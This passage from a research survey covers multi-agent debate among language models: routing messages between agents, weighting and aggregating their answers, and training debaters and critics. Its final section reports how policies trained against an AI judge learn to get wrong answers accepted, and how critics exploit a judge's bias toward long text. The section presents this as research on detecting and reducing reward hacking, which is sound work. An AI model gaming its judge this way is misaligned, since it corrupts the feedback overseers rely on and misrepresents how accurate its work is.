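This is better evidence for a learned controller than RUMAD's results, because the method beat a larger vote while using fewer tokens. Most of the gains were on tests the controllers had not trained on. On GSM-Hard, a harder version of the grade-school maths test, the controllers scored 73.5%, compared with 60.3% for the vote over 16 answers. On the two training tasks, the controllers were half a point ahead of that vote in maths and 1.7 points behind it in science.

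Part of the gain might come from better sampling settings rather than better peer selection. Removing the peer selector lowered accuracy the most, but none of the baselines is a vote that uses the learned settings. The evidence on conformity is also indirect, because the main results measure accuracy and tokens, not how often agents in the minority give in to the majority.

### A router without training

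PEAR, the system by Feng and colleagues, also changes the links each round, but its rules are hand-written. Each agent reports its confidence from 1 to 5. The router then scores possible patterns of links:

score = useful disagreement − links from dominant agents − links from unsure agents

The router scores each pattern of links between agents using terms with hand-set weights. The first term counts links that carry a critique from a confident agent to an unsure one with a different answer. The second penalises links from agents whose peers often accepted their earlier critiques. The router usually selects one of the highest-scoring patterns, and every agent receives critiques from two peers.

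Feng and colleagues proved that renaming the agents does not change which patterns the router prefers. This prevents a controller from learning to favour a fixed row in a table. They also proved that giving any router this symmetry does not change its expected accuracy when all agents are interchangeable.

Feng and colleagues ran six models on four tests. Across all 24 combinations, PEAR averaged 74.8%, while full connection and two random peers each averaged 69.0%. PEAR used about as many tokens as random selection, so the improvement came from choosing better links.

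A vote over several answers from one agent averaged only 58.6%, but the single-agent scores in these tests look too low. Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 34.5% alone on MATH-500, while the smaller Qwen3-8B scored 70.8% in tests by Wu and colleagues. Short length limits or unreadable answers could explain the difference. If so, extra rounds help partly by giving agents another chance to produce a readable answer. This problem affects the comparison with random selection less, because both methods use the same number of rounds.

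### Random peers and shorter debates

In other settings, random selection has been hard to outperform. *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of choosing two peers for each of eight copies of GPT-4o-mini. In the simplest, every agent read two different peers picked at random in each round. The learned alternative adapted AgentPrune, a method that trains a score for each link and keeps the highest-scoring links.

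| Method | Rounds | Average accuracy (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same two neighbours throughout | 14 | 76.3 | 57,300 |
| Learned links | 14 | 76.3 | 57,600 |
| Links guided by disagreement | 14 | 76.5 | 57,300 |
| Random peers | 14 | 76.9 | 57,400 |
| Random peers | 3 | 77.3 | 12,400 |

Most of the differences in accuracy, averaged over five tests, are too small to rank the methods, but the difference in token use is clear. Stopping after the third round saved 78% of the tokens, while changing the links saved almost none because every agent still read two messages. However, fourteen rounds is unusually long for a debate, so a system that already uses two or three would save much less by stopping early.

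Stopping early sometimes reduced accuracy. With GPT-4.1 agents on grade-school maths, accuracy was 91.3% after three rounds, compared with 96.0% after 14. Rules that stopped the debate once the answers had settled did not improve on the fixed limit. The most accurate version averaged 77.2% using 18,600 tokens.

The results are compatible with the gains from PEAR, which matches particular agents according to their answers and confidence. The learned links came from separate calibration questions, so they did not depend on the agents' current answers. The links guided by disagreement adjusted to those answers, but only by switching the whole group between general patterns.

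### Populations in which topology barely matters

In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) asked whether the pattern of links affects a group's final opinion at all. Each agent reported how likely it thought a single claim was to be true, rather than solving a problem. It then read a peer's estimate and updated its own.

Dhayalkar first measured such updates in eight models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Groups of 12 real agents then exchanged estimates for eight rounds over four topologies. On false claims, the average final belief, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed by at most 0.11 between topologies for the same model, and by up to 0.82 between models.

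Simulations of 10,000 agents applied the measured updates on 27 networks. Network connectivity explained almost none of the variation in the final average belief. Message wording and each model's tendency to drift upwards or downwards had much more influence. For four of the eight models, most simulated populations ended up believing false claims.

These results support the prediction of Choi and colleagues' counting model that identical agents with the same starting belief have the same expected belief under any fixed pattern of links. But in the large simulations, each agent met one random neighbour per round, and no controller chose neighbours based on their answers. The experiment shows that general connectivity matters little for opinions about a claim, but leaves open whether a controller can improve reasoning by sending a good argument to an agent that needs it.

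### Deciding whether to debate at all

Skipping a debate saves more computation than removing some of the links between agents, and it can also protect accuracy. *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026) tested debate on a task about how parts of an argument relate. Debating every case improved 249 predictions and made 236 worse. When the system's first prediction was very confident, 62% of the changes debate made were for the worse. A simple confidence threshold limited debate to the least certain 14% of cases.

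*iMAD* (2025) trains a classifier to decide, from signs of hesitation in a single agent's answer, whether to start a debate. On medical exam questions, the system used 62.7% fewer tokens than a vote over repeated samples and was 4.7% more accurate. On MMLU, the classifier skipped 3.5% of questions on which debate would have helped, often because the agent's wrong answer was worded confidently.

Learned control can continue after the debate starts. *Meta-Moderator* (2026) trains a moderator to decide when to stop and which answer to give. In *Reinforcement Learning of Communication in a Mesh of Small Language Models* (2026), the system uses a learned confidence score to select speakers and listeners and to check each revision.

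### When learned links earn their cost

A fair test of learned links needs to compare them with both random links and a vote with a similar budget. Ye and colleagues made both comparisons. Unlike RUMAD's controller, theirs reads the messages. It decides whether an agent should receive each message, one at a time, and each message it accepts becomes part of the input for the next decision. If the basic reward is a, a decision that changes a wrong answer to a right one receives 2a, and a decision that changes a right answer to a wrong one receives −2a. Dropping a message when the answer is already right receives a.

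Three models, from the Grok, GPT and Mistral families, debated for three rounds on 100 questions per test. The controller scored 68.2% on hard maths problems, compared with 64.5% for random links and 64.0% for a vote that used slightly more computation. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the controller scored 66.3%, and the vote scored 66.2% with about a fifth less computation. The controller used 98% to 99% as much computation as linking every model to every other.

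The table compares the gains in percentage points. A dash means that the main results include no such comparison.

| Study | Agents | Control of the exchange | Gain over random links | Gain over a vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RUMAD* | 6, from three models | Learned, changes each round | – | – |
| Yang and Thomason | 3 copies | Learned choice to persist, refine or concede | – | 6.3 |
| Wu and colleagues | 3 copies with different personas | Learned, changes each round | – | 5.7 and 6.8, against 16 answers |
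| Ye and colleagues | 3 different models | Learned, based on the messages | 2.2 to 3.7 | 0.2 to 5.3 |
| Feng and colleagues | 5 copies | Hand-written, changes each round | 5.7 | 16.1, against unusually low scores |
| Wang and colleagues | 8 copies | Learned, fixed before the debate | −0.6 | – |

The two systems that beat random links, PEAR and the controller by Ye and colleagues, chose messages for each agent according to what the agents had just written. Links guided by the whole group's disagreement also responded to the debate, but they scored slightly lower on average than random peers. Links fixed before the debate did not beat random peers either, at least among identical agents, where no peer is reliably better than another. A controller has more to learn in a mixed group, where one model may be better at maths and another at science. PEAR's results suggest that even copies of one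 model can benefit when the router matches particular agents by their current answers and confidence.

Adding agents does not necessarily make a controller worthwhile. RUMAD's accuracy on MMLU rose from 66.6% with three agents to 70.3% with nine, but its token use rose from 2,300 to 17,600. In *HCP-MAD* (2026), groups of more than two debaters were about as accurate as a pair and used many more tokens.

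Saving tokens is rarely enough reason to train the links. Suppose training takes 1,000 fully connected debates of 36,700 tokens each, and the controller then saves 4,400 tokens per question, as limiting each agent to two peers did in the five-agent example. The savings would match the tokens used in training after about 8,300 questions. Giving each agent two random peers would save the same amount from the first question, so learned links are worth training only if they improve answers or keep agents silent when another message would not help.

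## Learning to combine answers and evidence

A multi-agent system must combine several answers into one, however its agents are linked. A majority vote gives every answer the same weight. An aggregator can improve on this by giving more weight to accurate agents. A language model can also learn to read all the solutions and write a new one.

### Weighting agents by accuracy

Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question. They are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. If both answers are equally likely beforehand, the best rule gives an agent with accuracy p a weight of

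log(p / (1 − p))

and chooses the answer with the higher total. The weights are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41. If the strong agent answers yes and the other two answer no, yes wins by 2.20 to 0.81. The strong agent's answer gives odds of 9 to 1 for yes, and the other two give odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1 against it. The combined odds are 4 to 1, so yes is right with a probability of 80%.

A majority vote would choose no. Over many questions, it would be right 79.2% of the time, compared with 90% for the weighted vote.

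In this example the weighted vote always matches the strong agent, so the other two add nothing. Weaker agents can change the result only if their combined weight exceeds the strongest agent's. With four agents whose accuracies are 90%, 80%, 70% and 60%, the three weaker ones have a combined weight of 2.64, compared with 2.20 for the strongest. When all three agree against the strongest agent, the vote adopts their answer, which raises accuracy from 90% to 91.2%.

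In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026) extend this rule to questions with K options, where the weight becomes log((K − 1)p / (1 − p)). They prove that no other rule using the same information is more accurate if the agents err independently. Before aggregating, they shuffle the option labels so that each agent's errors fall evenly on the wrong labels. Two agents are less likely to choose the same wrong answer when there are four options instead of two, so their agreement is stronger evidence. If the two 60% agents agree against the 90% agent, the 90% agent has an 80% chance of being right with two options, but a 55% chance with four.

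### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Measuring accuracy normally requires questions with known answers. Ai and colleagues avoid this by using how often the agents agree, which needs no training and no answer key. For two options, let an agent's edge over guessing be e = 2p − 1. If agents i and j err independently,

2 × agreement rate − 1 = eᵢ × eⱼ

In the first example, the edges are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. The strong agent agrees with each weak one on 58% of questions, and the weak agents agree with each other on 52%. These rates imply that the products of the pairs' edges are 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. The square of the strong agent's edge is 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64, so its edge is 0.8 and its accuracy is 90%. One version of the Optimal Weight rule finds the accuracies that best fit all the agreement rates.

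Their other rule, Inverse Surprising Popularity, compares an answer's votes with an expected number. To calculate that number, it takes each agent in turn and estimates how the others would have answered if that agent had chosen differently. With two options, this reduces to a weighted vote in which an agent's weight is

1 + average of (2 × agreement rate − 1) over the other agents

Suppose two of four agents are always right and the other two guess. If both guessers choose the wrong answer, a plain vote is tied. The accurate agents always agree with each other and agree with the guessers half the time, so each has a weight of 1.33. The guessers each have a weight of 1, and the right answer wins by 2.67 to 2.

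These weights can't exceed 2, so a very strong agent gets too little influence. In the 90%, 60% and 60% example, the weights are 1.16, 1.10 and 1.10, and the two weak agents still outvote the strong one. A second version of Optimal Weight corrects this by treating the answers from Inverse Surprising Popularity as provisional labels, measuring each agent's accuracy against them, and applying the logarithmic weights.

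### When agents share errors

As in the belief model, two agents that always agree provide only as much evidence as one. Suppose an agent that is 80% accurate disagrees with two that are each 70% accurate. If all three err independently, the pair has a 58% chance of being right, and the weighted rule correctly chooses the pair's answer. If the pair are copies, the single agent has a 63% chance of being right, but the rule still chooses the pair's answer.

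Shared errors also distort accuracy estimates. If the two 60% agents in the first example were copies, they would agree on every question, and the agreement formula would estimate their accuracy at 100% and the strong agent's at 58%. Agreement indicates accuracy only when agents agree because they are right. Ai and colleagues extend their proofs to agents that all find the same questions hard, but still assume independent errors on each question.

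They tested the rules on four models from different families, the strongest being GPT-4o, using three tests. In UltraFeedback, the models predict which response in each pair is preferred. The second test is the MMLU exam. In the third, from the Indian health charity ARMMAN, the models predict which mothers will drop out of a phone-based information programme. The table gives accuracy in percent. Both versions of Optimal Weight scored the same.

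| Test | Majority vote | Inverse Surprising Popularity | Optimal Weight | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 72.2 | 73.3 | 73.7 | 73.1 |
| MMLU | 89.3 | 90.0 | 90.4 | 91.0 |
| ARMMAN | 85.2 | 85.8 | 85.8 | 85.3 |

The gains over voting are small but consistent. On MMLU, the best single model still beat every rule, although finding that model requires an answer key. The rules helped more on 13,886 MMLU questions where at least two models chose the same wrong option. Voting got 17.2% of these right, compared with 18.7% for Inverse Surprising Popularity and 24.8% for Optimal Weight.

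Adding four weaker models from the same families lowered Optimal Weight's accuracy on MMLU to 88.5–88.6%. With ideal weights, extra answers could not lower expected accuracy, because the rule could give them no weight. The drop therefore suggests that the estimated weights were wrong, perhaps because related models share errors.

### Training a model to read the solutions

A weighted vote gives an agent the same weight on every question, however good or bad its reasoning. Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, trained a language model called AggLM to read the solutions instead. Training has four steps:

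1. A frozen generator, Qwen3-1.7B, writes 128 solutions to each of about 40,000 maths problems.
2. The trainer divides each problem's solutions into 16 groups of eight.
3. The aggregator, which starts as a copy of the same model, reads the problem and one group. Its prompt warns that any, all or none of the solutions may be correct, and tells it to fix mistakes and combine useful ideas.
4. The aggregator writes its own solution eight times. Each attempt earns 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, and GRPO updates the aggregator.

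The researchers call a group "easy" if its most common answer is right and "hard" if that answer is wrong. The original data had 270 easy groups for every 100 hard ones. An aggregator trained on this mix can earn most of the available reward by copying the most common answer. If it trains only on hard groups, it rarely earns any reward and may also learn to reject majority answers that are right.

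Zhao and colleagues kept all the hard groups and added 50 easy groups for every 100 hard ones. Averaged over four contests, the aggregator scored 46.5% with this mix, 43.0% with all the easy groups and 41.7% with none. The untrained aggregator scored 41.5%. The ratio mattered little, since even five easy groups per 100 hard ones gave 45.7%.

### Scores, transfer and cost

The contests were the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME and of HMMT, the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament. Each has 30 problems, and the researchers sampled 16 groups of eight solutions per problem. The table gives average accuracy in percent. The last column is the share of groups with at least one right answer, which is the highest accuracy possible for a method that only chooses among the eight solutions.

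| Source of the eight solutions | One solution | Majority vote | Untrained aggregator | AggLM | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 33.0 | 42.4 | 41.5 | 46.5 | 54.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.8 | 65.3 | 65.7 | 68.9 | 74.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B without extended reasoning | 7.9 | 12.4 | 18.7 | 19.9 | 21.9 |

AggLM was not trained on solutions from the 8B model, but it beat a vote over them by 3.6 points. Most of that gain came from HMMT, where the vote was wrong more often. AggLM improved on the vote most when the leading answer had few votes, and matched it when that answer had many.

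Choosing a solution with a separately trained scoring model worked less well. The scoring model AceMath-72B, which is more than 40 times the size of AggLM, averaged 37.1% on the 1.7B model's solutions, below the plain vote.

The last row of the table shows that poor candidates can limit an aggregator's accuracy. Training added only 1.2 points there, and AggLM's 19.9% was well below the 33.0% that the original 1.7B model scored by solving the problems from scratch. However, solving a problem from scratch takes about three times as many tokens as aggregating solutions to it.

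With extended reasoning, each solution takes about 10,800 tokens to write, and the aggregator writes another 3,400. Eight solutions and one aggregation therefore use about 90,000 written tokens, 4% more than a vote over the same eight. A vote over 16 solutions uses about 173,000 tokens, and it scored lower than AggLM with eight solutions on three of the four contests. These figures exclude the tokens the aggregator reads.

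Zhao and colleagues also trained the generator on the same problems to check whether the additional training data explained the gain. Its accuracy with one solution rose only from 33.0% to 34.5%. They did not report the accuracy of a vote among the trained generator's solutions, which would have been a closer comparison. A single model trained to both generate and aggregate scored 45.7% as an aggregator, so the two roles don't need separate models.

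Qi and colleagues (2025) developed a similar method at about the same time in *Learning to reason across parallel samples for LLM reasoning*. Their Sample Set Aggregator is a small model that reads several samples in one prompt and writes a final answer. They also trained it with reinforcement learning, but reported smaller gains than those for AggLM. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AggLM benefited from starting with a reasoning model and from balancing easy and hard groups. Their experiments support the second explanation, but they did not test the two methods on the same problems.

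### Why candidates become alike

AggLM keeps its generator frozen, so training cannot make the generator's solutions more useful to the aggregator. Training the generator with ordinary reinforcement learning may not help much, because it rewards each solution separately and so favours whichever approach works most often.

Suppose one method solves 60% of problems, another solves the other 40%, and the model can't tell in advance which method a problem needs. Always using the first method gives 60% accuracy per attempt, while choosing at random gives 50%, so training pushes the model towards always using the first. But then four attempts all fail on the same 40% of problems. With random choice, at least one of the four attempts uses the right method 94% of the time, and an aggregator that recognises the correct answer could reach that accuracy.

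*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) presents ParaGator, which trains one model both to generate candidate answers and to aggregate them into a final answer. The model earns reward as a generator when at least one of its k answers is right (pass@k), and as an aggregator only when its own final answer is right. The aggregator always trains on fresh candidates from the current generator, so it learns from the kind of answers it will receive in use.

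The generator's advantage for an answer is the chance that a set of k answers containing it succeeds, minus the average chance for all sets of k. Suppose one of eight answers is right, k is 4, and a set succeeds if it includes the right answer. Half of all sets of four include it, so the average is 0.5. The right answer's advantage is 1 − 0.5 = +0.5. A wrong answer has a 3/7 chance of sharing its set with the right one, so its advantage is 0.43 − 0.5 = −0.07.

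The table compares these values with ordinary advantages, both without division by the standard deviation.

| Right answers out of 8 | Ordinary: right | Ordinary: wrong | Pass@4: right | Pass@4: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.88 | −0.13 | +0.50 | −0.07 |
| 2 | +0.75 | −0.25 | +0.21 | −0.07 |
| 4 | +0.50 | −0.50 | +0.01 | −0.01 |
| 6 | +0.25 | −0.75 | 0 | 0 |

Once half the answers to a question are right, the pass@4 reward barely changes the model. This allows less common approaches to persist and concentrates training on questions the model rarely solves. However, the reward depends only on how many answers are right, so it encourages variety indirectly. It also doesn't increase when the candidates help the aggregator succeed.

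### What joint training changed

Aggarwal and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 10,000 maths problems. In testing, the model can aggregate repeatedly by writing several combined solutions and using them as the next candidates. The table gives average percentage accuracy on four maths tests.

| Training | First answers | At least one of four right | After one aggregation | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
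| None | 15.5 | 25.7 | 14.3 | 11.5 |
| Generator only | 24.9 | 33.6 | 26.5 | 28.1 |
| Aggregator only, on stored candidates | 19.7 | 27.4 | 25.5 | 31.5 |
| Both, with ordinary rewards | 24.9 | 33.2 | 26.7 | 27.5 |
| ParaGator | 26.2 | 37.2 | 30.3 | 34.0 |

The last two rows differ only in the generator's reward. The pass@k reward raised the share of questions with at least one correct candidate by 4.0 points and accuracy after three aggregations by 6.5 points.

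The figures also support the concern about similar candidates, though ordinary training had a modest effect. Three extra attempts added 10.3 points for the original model, 8.6 after ordinary generator training and 11.1 with ParaGator.

The advantage was less consistent when training started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a stronger model already trained with reinforcement learning. On science and maths questions whose answers are expressions such as equations or matrices, ParaGator scored 58.1% after aggregation, compared with 58.7% for joint training with ordinary rewards. On competition maths, ParaGator scored 61.4% and joint training scored 58.9%. These comparisons leave out a majority vote over the trained models' first answers, so they don't show how much aggregation adds beyond voting.

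### Final answers better than any candidate

A vote can be right only if at least one candidate answer is right. An aggregator that writes its own solution might be right even when every candidate is wrong, but the evidence for this is mixed.

Aggarwal and colleagues had two Qwen models aggregate candidate answers repeatedly, without training them for the task. Accuracy never exceeded the share of questions with at least one right answer among the first four candidates, and they conclude that models cannot build correct solutions from incorrect ones. The result doesn't establish this, because accuracy is averaged over all questions. If 80 of 100 questions have a right candidate, an aggregator could solve 70 of those and five of the other 20. Its accuracy would be 75%, still below 80%, even though it had produced five right answers from only wrong candidates.

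Their training results also suggest the opposite. The model trained only as an aggregator reached 31.5% accuracy after three rounds, although only 27.4% of questions had a correct answer among four first attempts. If it started from four candidates per question, it must have solved some problems for which all four were wrong.

Zhao and colleagues describe a problem in which AggLM had to find the area of a triangular region and all eight candidates were wrong. AggLM solved the problem again rather than only combining the candidates. It calculated the area as 507√3 and gave the correct final answer, 510, while noting that it disagreed with the others.

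When an answer has many parts, combining several attempts can also produce an answer better than any of them. *KARL* (2026) describes a search agent from the data company Databricks. The agent researches a question in several independent runs, then reads their final answers and writes a combined one. Databricks used reinforcement learning to train the agent to search, but did not separately train it to combine answers. On PMBench, a set of questions about internal company notes, the combined answer was better than all five individual answers 23.7% of the time.

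A PMBench answer contains about ten facts on average, and each fact counts towards the score. If one run finds facts 1 to 6 and another finds facts 5 to 9, merging them gives nine out of ten, even though the aggregator adds no facts of its own. In a maths problem with one final answer, two partly correct solutions both score zero, and merging them helps only if the aggregator can find and fix the errors.

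This difference largely reconciles the two results. It may not explain all of the gain in *KARL*, because *KARL*'s aggregator can also search again. With ten runs, the aggregator took an average of 2.1 steps on PMBench, so it often gathered more evidence before answering.

Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, compared two versions of an untrained aggregator, one that wrote a new answer and one that could only pick one of the eight existing answers. Writing a new answer helped more on open-ended research reports, where different runs contained different useful material, than on search questions, where a run was usually clearly right or clearly wrong.

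Even so, when the same model wrote and combined the answers, the aggregator's average score over six tests was about 8 to 9 points below that of the best of the eight candidates. A stronger aggregator did beat the best of eight on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of difficult document searches, so using a more capable model to combine answers can also produce a better answer than any of the candidates.

### Weighing retrieved evidence

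When agents search for information, their final answers leave out most of the evidence behind them. The aggregator built by Lee and colleagues can look through each agent's searches and the documents it found. It scored 2.4 to 5.3 points higher on average, depending on the model, than an aggregator that read only the final answers. Using Lee and colleagues' aggregator added 5.7% to the cost of the eight runs.

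The aggregator had more trouble using evidence than finding it. The researchers examined failures by MiniMax-M2.5 on questions where at least one run had the right answer. On DeepSearchQA, which asks for complete lists of answers, the aggregator had found the right information but misread or ignored it in 58% of the failures. Plausible but wrong runs misled it in about 12%.

Training can improve how a model uses the documents it has found. The *KARL* experiments include 87 BrowseComp-Plus questions on which the original model and two successive trained versions all retrieved every necessary document. Accuracy on these questions rose from 53% to 64% after the first stage of training and to 71% after the second, an improvement that must come from how the models used the documents. The trained versions also made fewer searches after they had everything they needed.

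A trained model can also learn which evidence to keep. When the history of a search grows too long, *KARL*'s agent summarises it and continues from the summary. Training rewards the summaries through the final answer, so a summary that drops an important fact tends to earn less. To measure this skill separately, the researchers let one model search and another write the summaries:

| Model that searches | Original model summarises (%) | Trained model summarises (%) |
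|---|---|---|
| Original | 44 | 54 |
| Trained | 46 | 57 |

Replacing the summariser raised accuracy by 10 or 11 points, while replacing the searcher raised it by only 2 or 3. Much of the benefit of training on this task therefore came from deciding what to keep. The tests do not separate contradictory documents from irrelevant or incomplete ones, so they do not show whether the model learned to judge which of two conflicting sources to believe.

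## Training opposed debaters to convince a judge

AggLM and ParaGator learned to combine answers by training on problems with known solutions, but many tasks have no answer key. Tests can check whether a program runs but not whether it will be easy to maintain, and no script can score an open-ended research plan. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, add that one attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens, far more than people can read at the speed training requires. They expect developers to use current AI models as judges when they train the next generation.

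Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses a model's verdict as the reward. The judge makes mistakes, and the generator learns to exploit them during training. Adversarial debate adds a critic, which is rewarded for convincing the judge that the generator's answer is wrong. Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a defence lawyer, who argues the case regardless of the truth. They accept that the critic may lie as long as the generator's answers become more accurate, because the developer keeps only the generator's first answer after training.

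### Why a lone model learns to exploit its judge

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and a model is right 60% of the time. Its average reward is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66. If its accuracy improves to 70%, the reward rises to 0.72. But if the model learns to write wrong answers that the judge accepts 80% of the time, the reward rises to about 0.86 even if accuracy falls to 55%.

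Questions that the model cannot solve make this worse. When answers are checked for correctness, GRPO learns nothing from these questions because every attempt gets the same reward. But if a judge decides the reward and accepts two of eight wrong attempts, training makes those two convincing errors more likely.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) measured this effect with two small Qwen2.5 models on grade-school maths. A frozen judge read each solution without seeing the correct answer, and its confidence in the solution was the model's reward in GRPO training. Wang tried 12 combinations of model and judge. On new problems, the judge's acceptance rate rose in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded it, but average accuracy did not rise by more than four points in any combination.

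The table shows the 0.5-billion-parameter model with four of its judges, before training and after 150 steps.

| Judge | Answers accepted (%) | Accuracy (%) | Fooled fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 62 → 100 | 33 → 2 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57 → 91 | 33 → 25 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60 → 88 | 33 → 30 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47 → 58 | 33 → 33 | 0.37 |

The fooled fraction is the increase in the judge's acceptance rate for wrong answers, divided by the largest increase possible. The Qwen2.5 7B judge accepted 16% of wrong answers at the start and 47% late in training, so its fooled fraction is (0.47 − 0.16) / (1 − 0.16) = 0.37.

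Some of the accepted errors were simple. In one problem, three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The 1.5-billion-parameter model worked out all three numbers correctly but gave their sum as 31 instead of 41, and the 7B judge accepted the answer.

Wang also trained both models with checked answers in place of the judge. The larger one gained 5.4 points, so its accuracy had stayed flat under the judges because of their reward. The smaller one gained 2.2 points, within the margin of error, so a better judge might not have helped it much in such a short run.

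Almost all the judges were at least as large as the policies they judged, so a policy can exploit a judge that is no weaker than itself. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start tended to be harder to fool, and this initial ability was a better predictor than the difference in ability between judge and policy. The 3B judge had a larger lead over the 0.5B policy than the 7B judge had over the 1.5B policy, but the 0.5B policy fooled its judge 3.5 times sooner. Twelve combinations are too few to separate the two explanations formally.

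### An early success with reading questions

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first paper to show that debate training could make a judge more accurate. Two copies of Llama 3 8B debated multiple-choice questions about short stories, with one defending the correct answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. The judge could read only the passages of the story that the debaters quoted.

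The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo fine-tuned on human verdicts. Before fine-tuning, it agreed with a lone advocate 72% of the time, although the advocate was right only half the time.

The debaters first imitated existing debates and then learned from their own, through a form of preference training:

1. At each turn, the debater writes two alternative speeches for the same side.
2. The debate continues from both speeches to the end, and the judge states its confidence in the debater's answer.
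3. The trainer turns the difference in confidence into a target probability that the first speech is better.
4. The model learns to favour the better speech by about that much, without moving too far from its starting point.

For speeches with expected confidences r₁ and r₂, the target in step 3 is

1 / (1 + e^(−7(r₁ − r₂)))

If one speech leads to a confidence of 0.7 and the other to 0.5, the target is 0.80. Ordinary preference training would record only that the first speech won.

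Arnesen and colleagues trained a debater using a reward that never used the correct answers. On 433 questions, training raised the debater's win rate against an average opponent from 31% to 67% and the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. They also trained a consultant, a model that argues for an assigned answer with no opponent. The consultant became more persuasive, but the judge became no more accurate.

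The trained debaters quoted nearly twice as much of the story as before, while the trained consultant quoted less and repeated itself more. The debaters' success also carried over to a different judge. Their win rates with the trained judge and with an untrained GPT-4o correlated at 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultants, which had apparently learned what worked on one particular judge.

Most of the benefit of debate came from showing the judge evidence for both sides, and rebuttal added little. Averaged over the stages of training, the judge was right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% of the time after reading arguments from two consultants who defended opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches. The judge was also as accurate after one-turn debates, in which neither debater could reply to the other, as after two-turn debates.

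Arnesen and colleagues assigned each debater an answer and measured whether the judge chose correctly. This leaves open whether debate training would make a model's own answers more accurate, which is what matters if only the generator is used after training.

### A generator and a critic that share one model

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested this directly in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the paper that Brown-Cohen and Kenton's article introduces. The team used maths problems similar to those in the AIME contest and, except in one comparison run, used the correct answers only to measure progress.

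One model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash plays both the generator and the critic, with a different prompt for each. The judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stays frozen. On its own, the judge model solved 66.7% of the held-out problems. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

Each debate follows these steps:

1. The generator reasons in private, then writes a solution with a final answer.
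2. The critic reads the problem and the solution, reasons in private, and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads everything except the private reasoning and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times independently.
4. The generator's reward r is the share of verdicts in its favour. The critic's reward is 1 − r.
5. The trainer updates the shared policy on both roles.

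If six of the eight verdicts favour the generator, it scores 0.75 and the critic scores 0.25. Averaging eight verdicts reduces the effect of the judge's random errors, but it cannot remove an error the judge makes every time.

To compare responses fairly, the trainer picks one turn at random and samples several responses to the same earlier text. Only those responses affect the update. About half of each batch therefore trains the generator and half trains the critic.

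#### Why the critic needed a word limit

In early experiments without a length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues attribute this to the judge's bias towards long arguments. A critic that always wins also ruins the generator's training, because right and wrong solutions then both earn a reward near zero, so training cannot favour the right ones. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy collapsed in these runs.

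The critic has an advantage because it moves second and can fit its argument to a finished solution, while the generator has to write a solution that will survive any criticism. Kenton and colleagues offset this advantage by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and deducting reward for any excess. They did not limit the length of the critic's private reasoning.

The three length limits gave similar training curves and peak accuracy, although the critic became more aggressive at 150 words and sometimes dominated. A limit can also keep a critic from fully explaining a subtle error, which may take more than 150 words. Kenton and colleagues expect debate training to teach players to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them.

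### What the critic changed

The table gives the highest accuracy on held-out problems for each kind of training.

| Training | Runs | Peak accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Generator alone, rewarded by the judge | 3 | 72.6 |
| Generator and critic, rewarded by the judge | 4 | 74.7 |
| Generator alone, rewarded for correct answers | 1 | 77.3 |

Using a judge in place of checked answers lowered accuracy from 77.3% to 72.6%. Debate raised it to 74.7%, recovering 45% of the loss. This 2.1-point gain is small, and the evidence for it is limited. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.87%, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several answers to one problem as independent. The debate group also pools runs with different word limits and prompts, while the three baseline runs differ only in their random seeds.

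The lone generator's accuracy rose, peaked and then fell while its reward kept rising. With debate, accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed near its peak. A developer without an answer key could not tell when accuracy had peaked, and so would not know when to stop training. A method that holds its accuracy is therefore safer.

#### Measuring the judge

Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which compares its verdicts with the correct ones. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for an uninformative one. With TP and FP for the right and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and TN and FN for the wrong and right answers that it rejects, the coefficient is

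(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

If 70 of 100 solutions are right, a judge that accepts 65 of those and 10 of the 30 wrong ones is 85% accurate and has a coefficient of 0.63. If the judge later begins to accept almost everything, with 69 right solutions and 25 wrong ones accepted, its accuracy falls only to 74%, but its coefficient drops to 0.29, which makes the problem easier to detect.

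For the lone generator, this coefficient fell steadily during training. With debate, it stayed stable for much longer.

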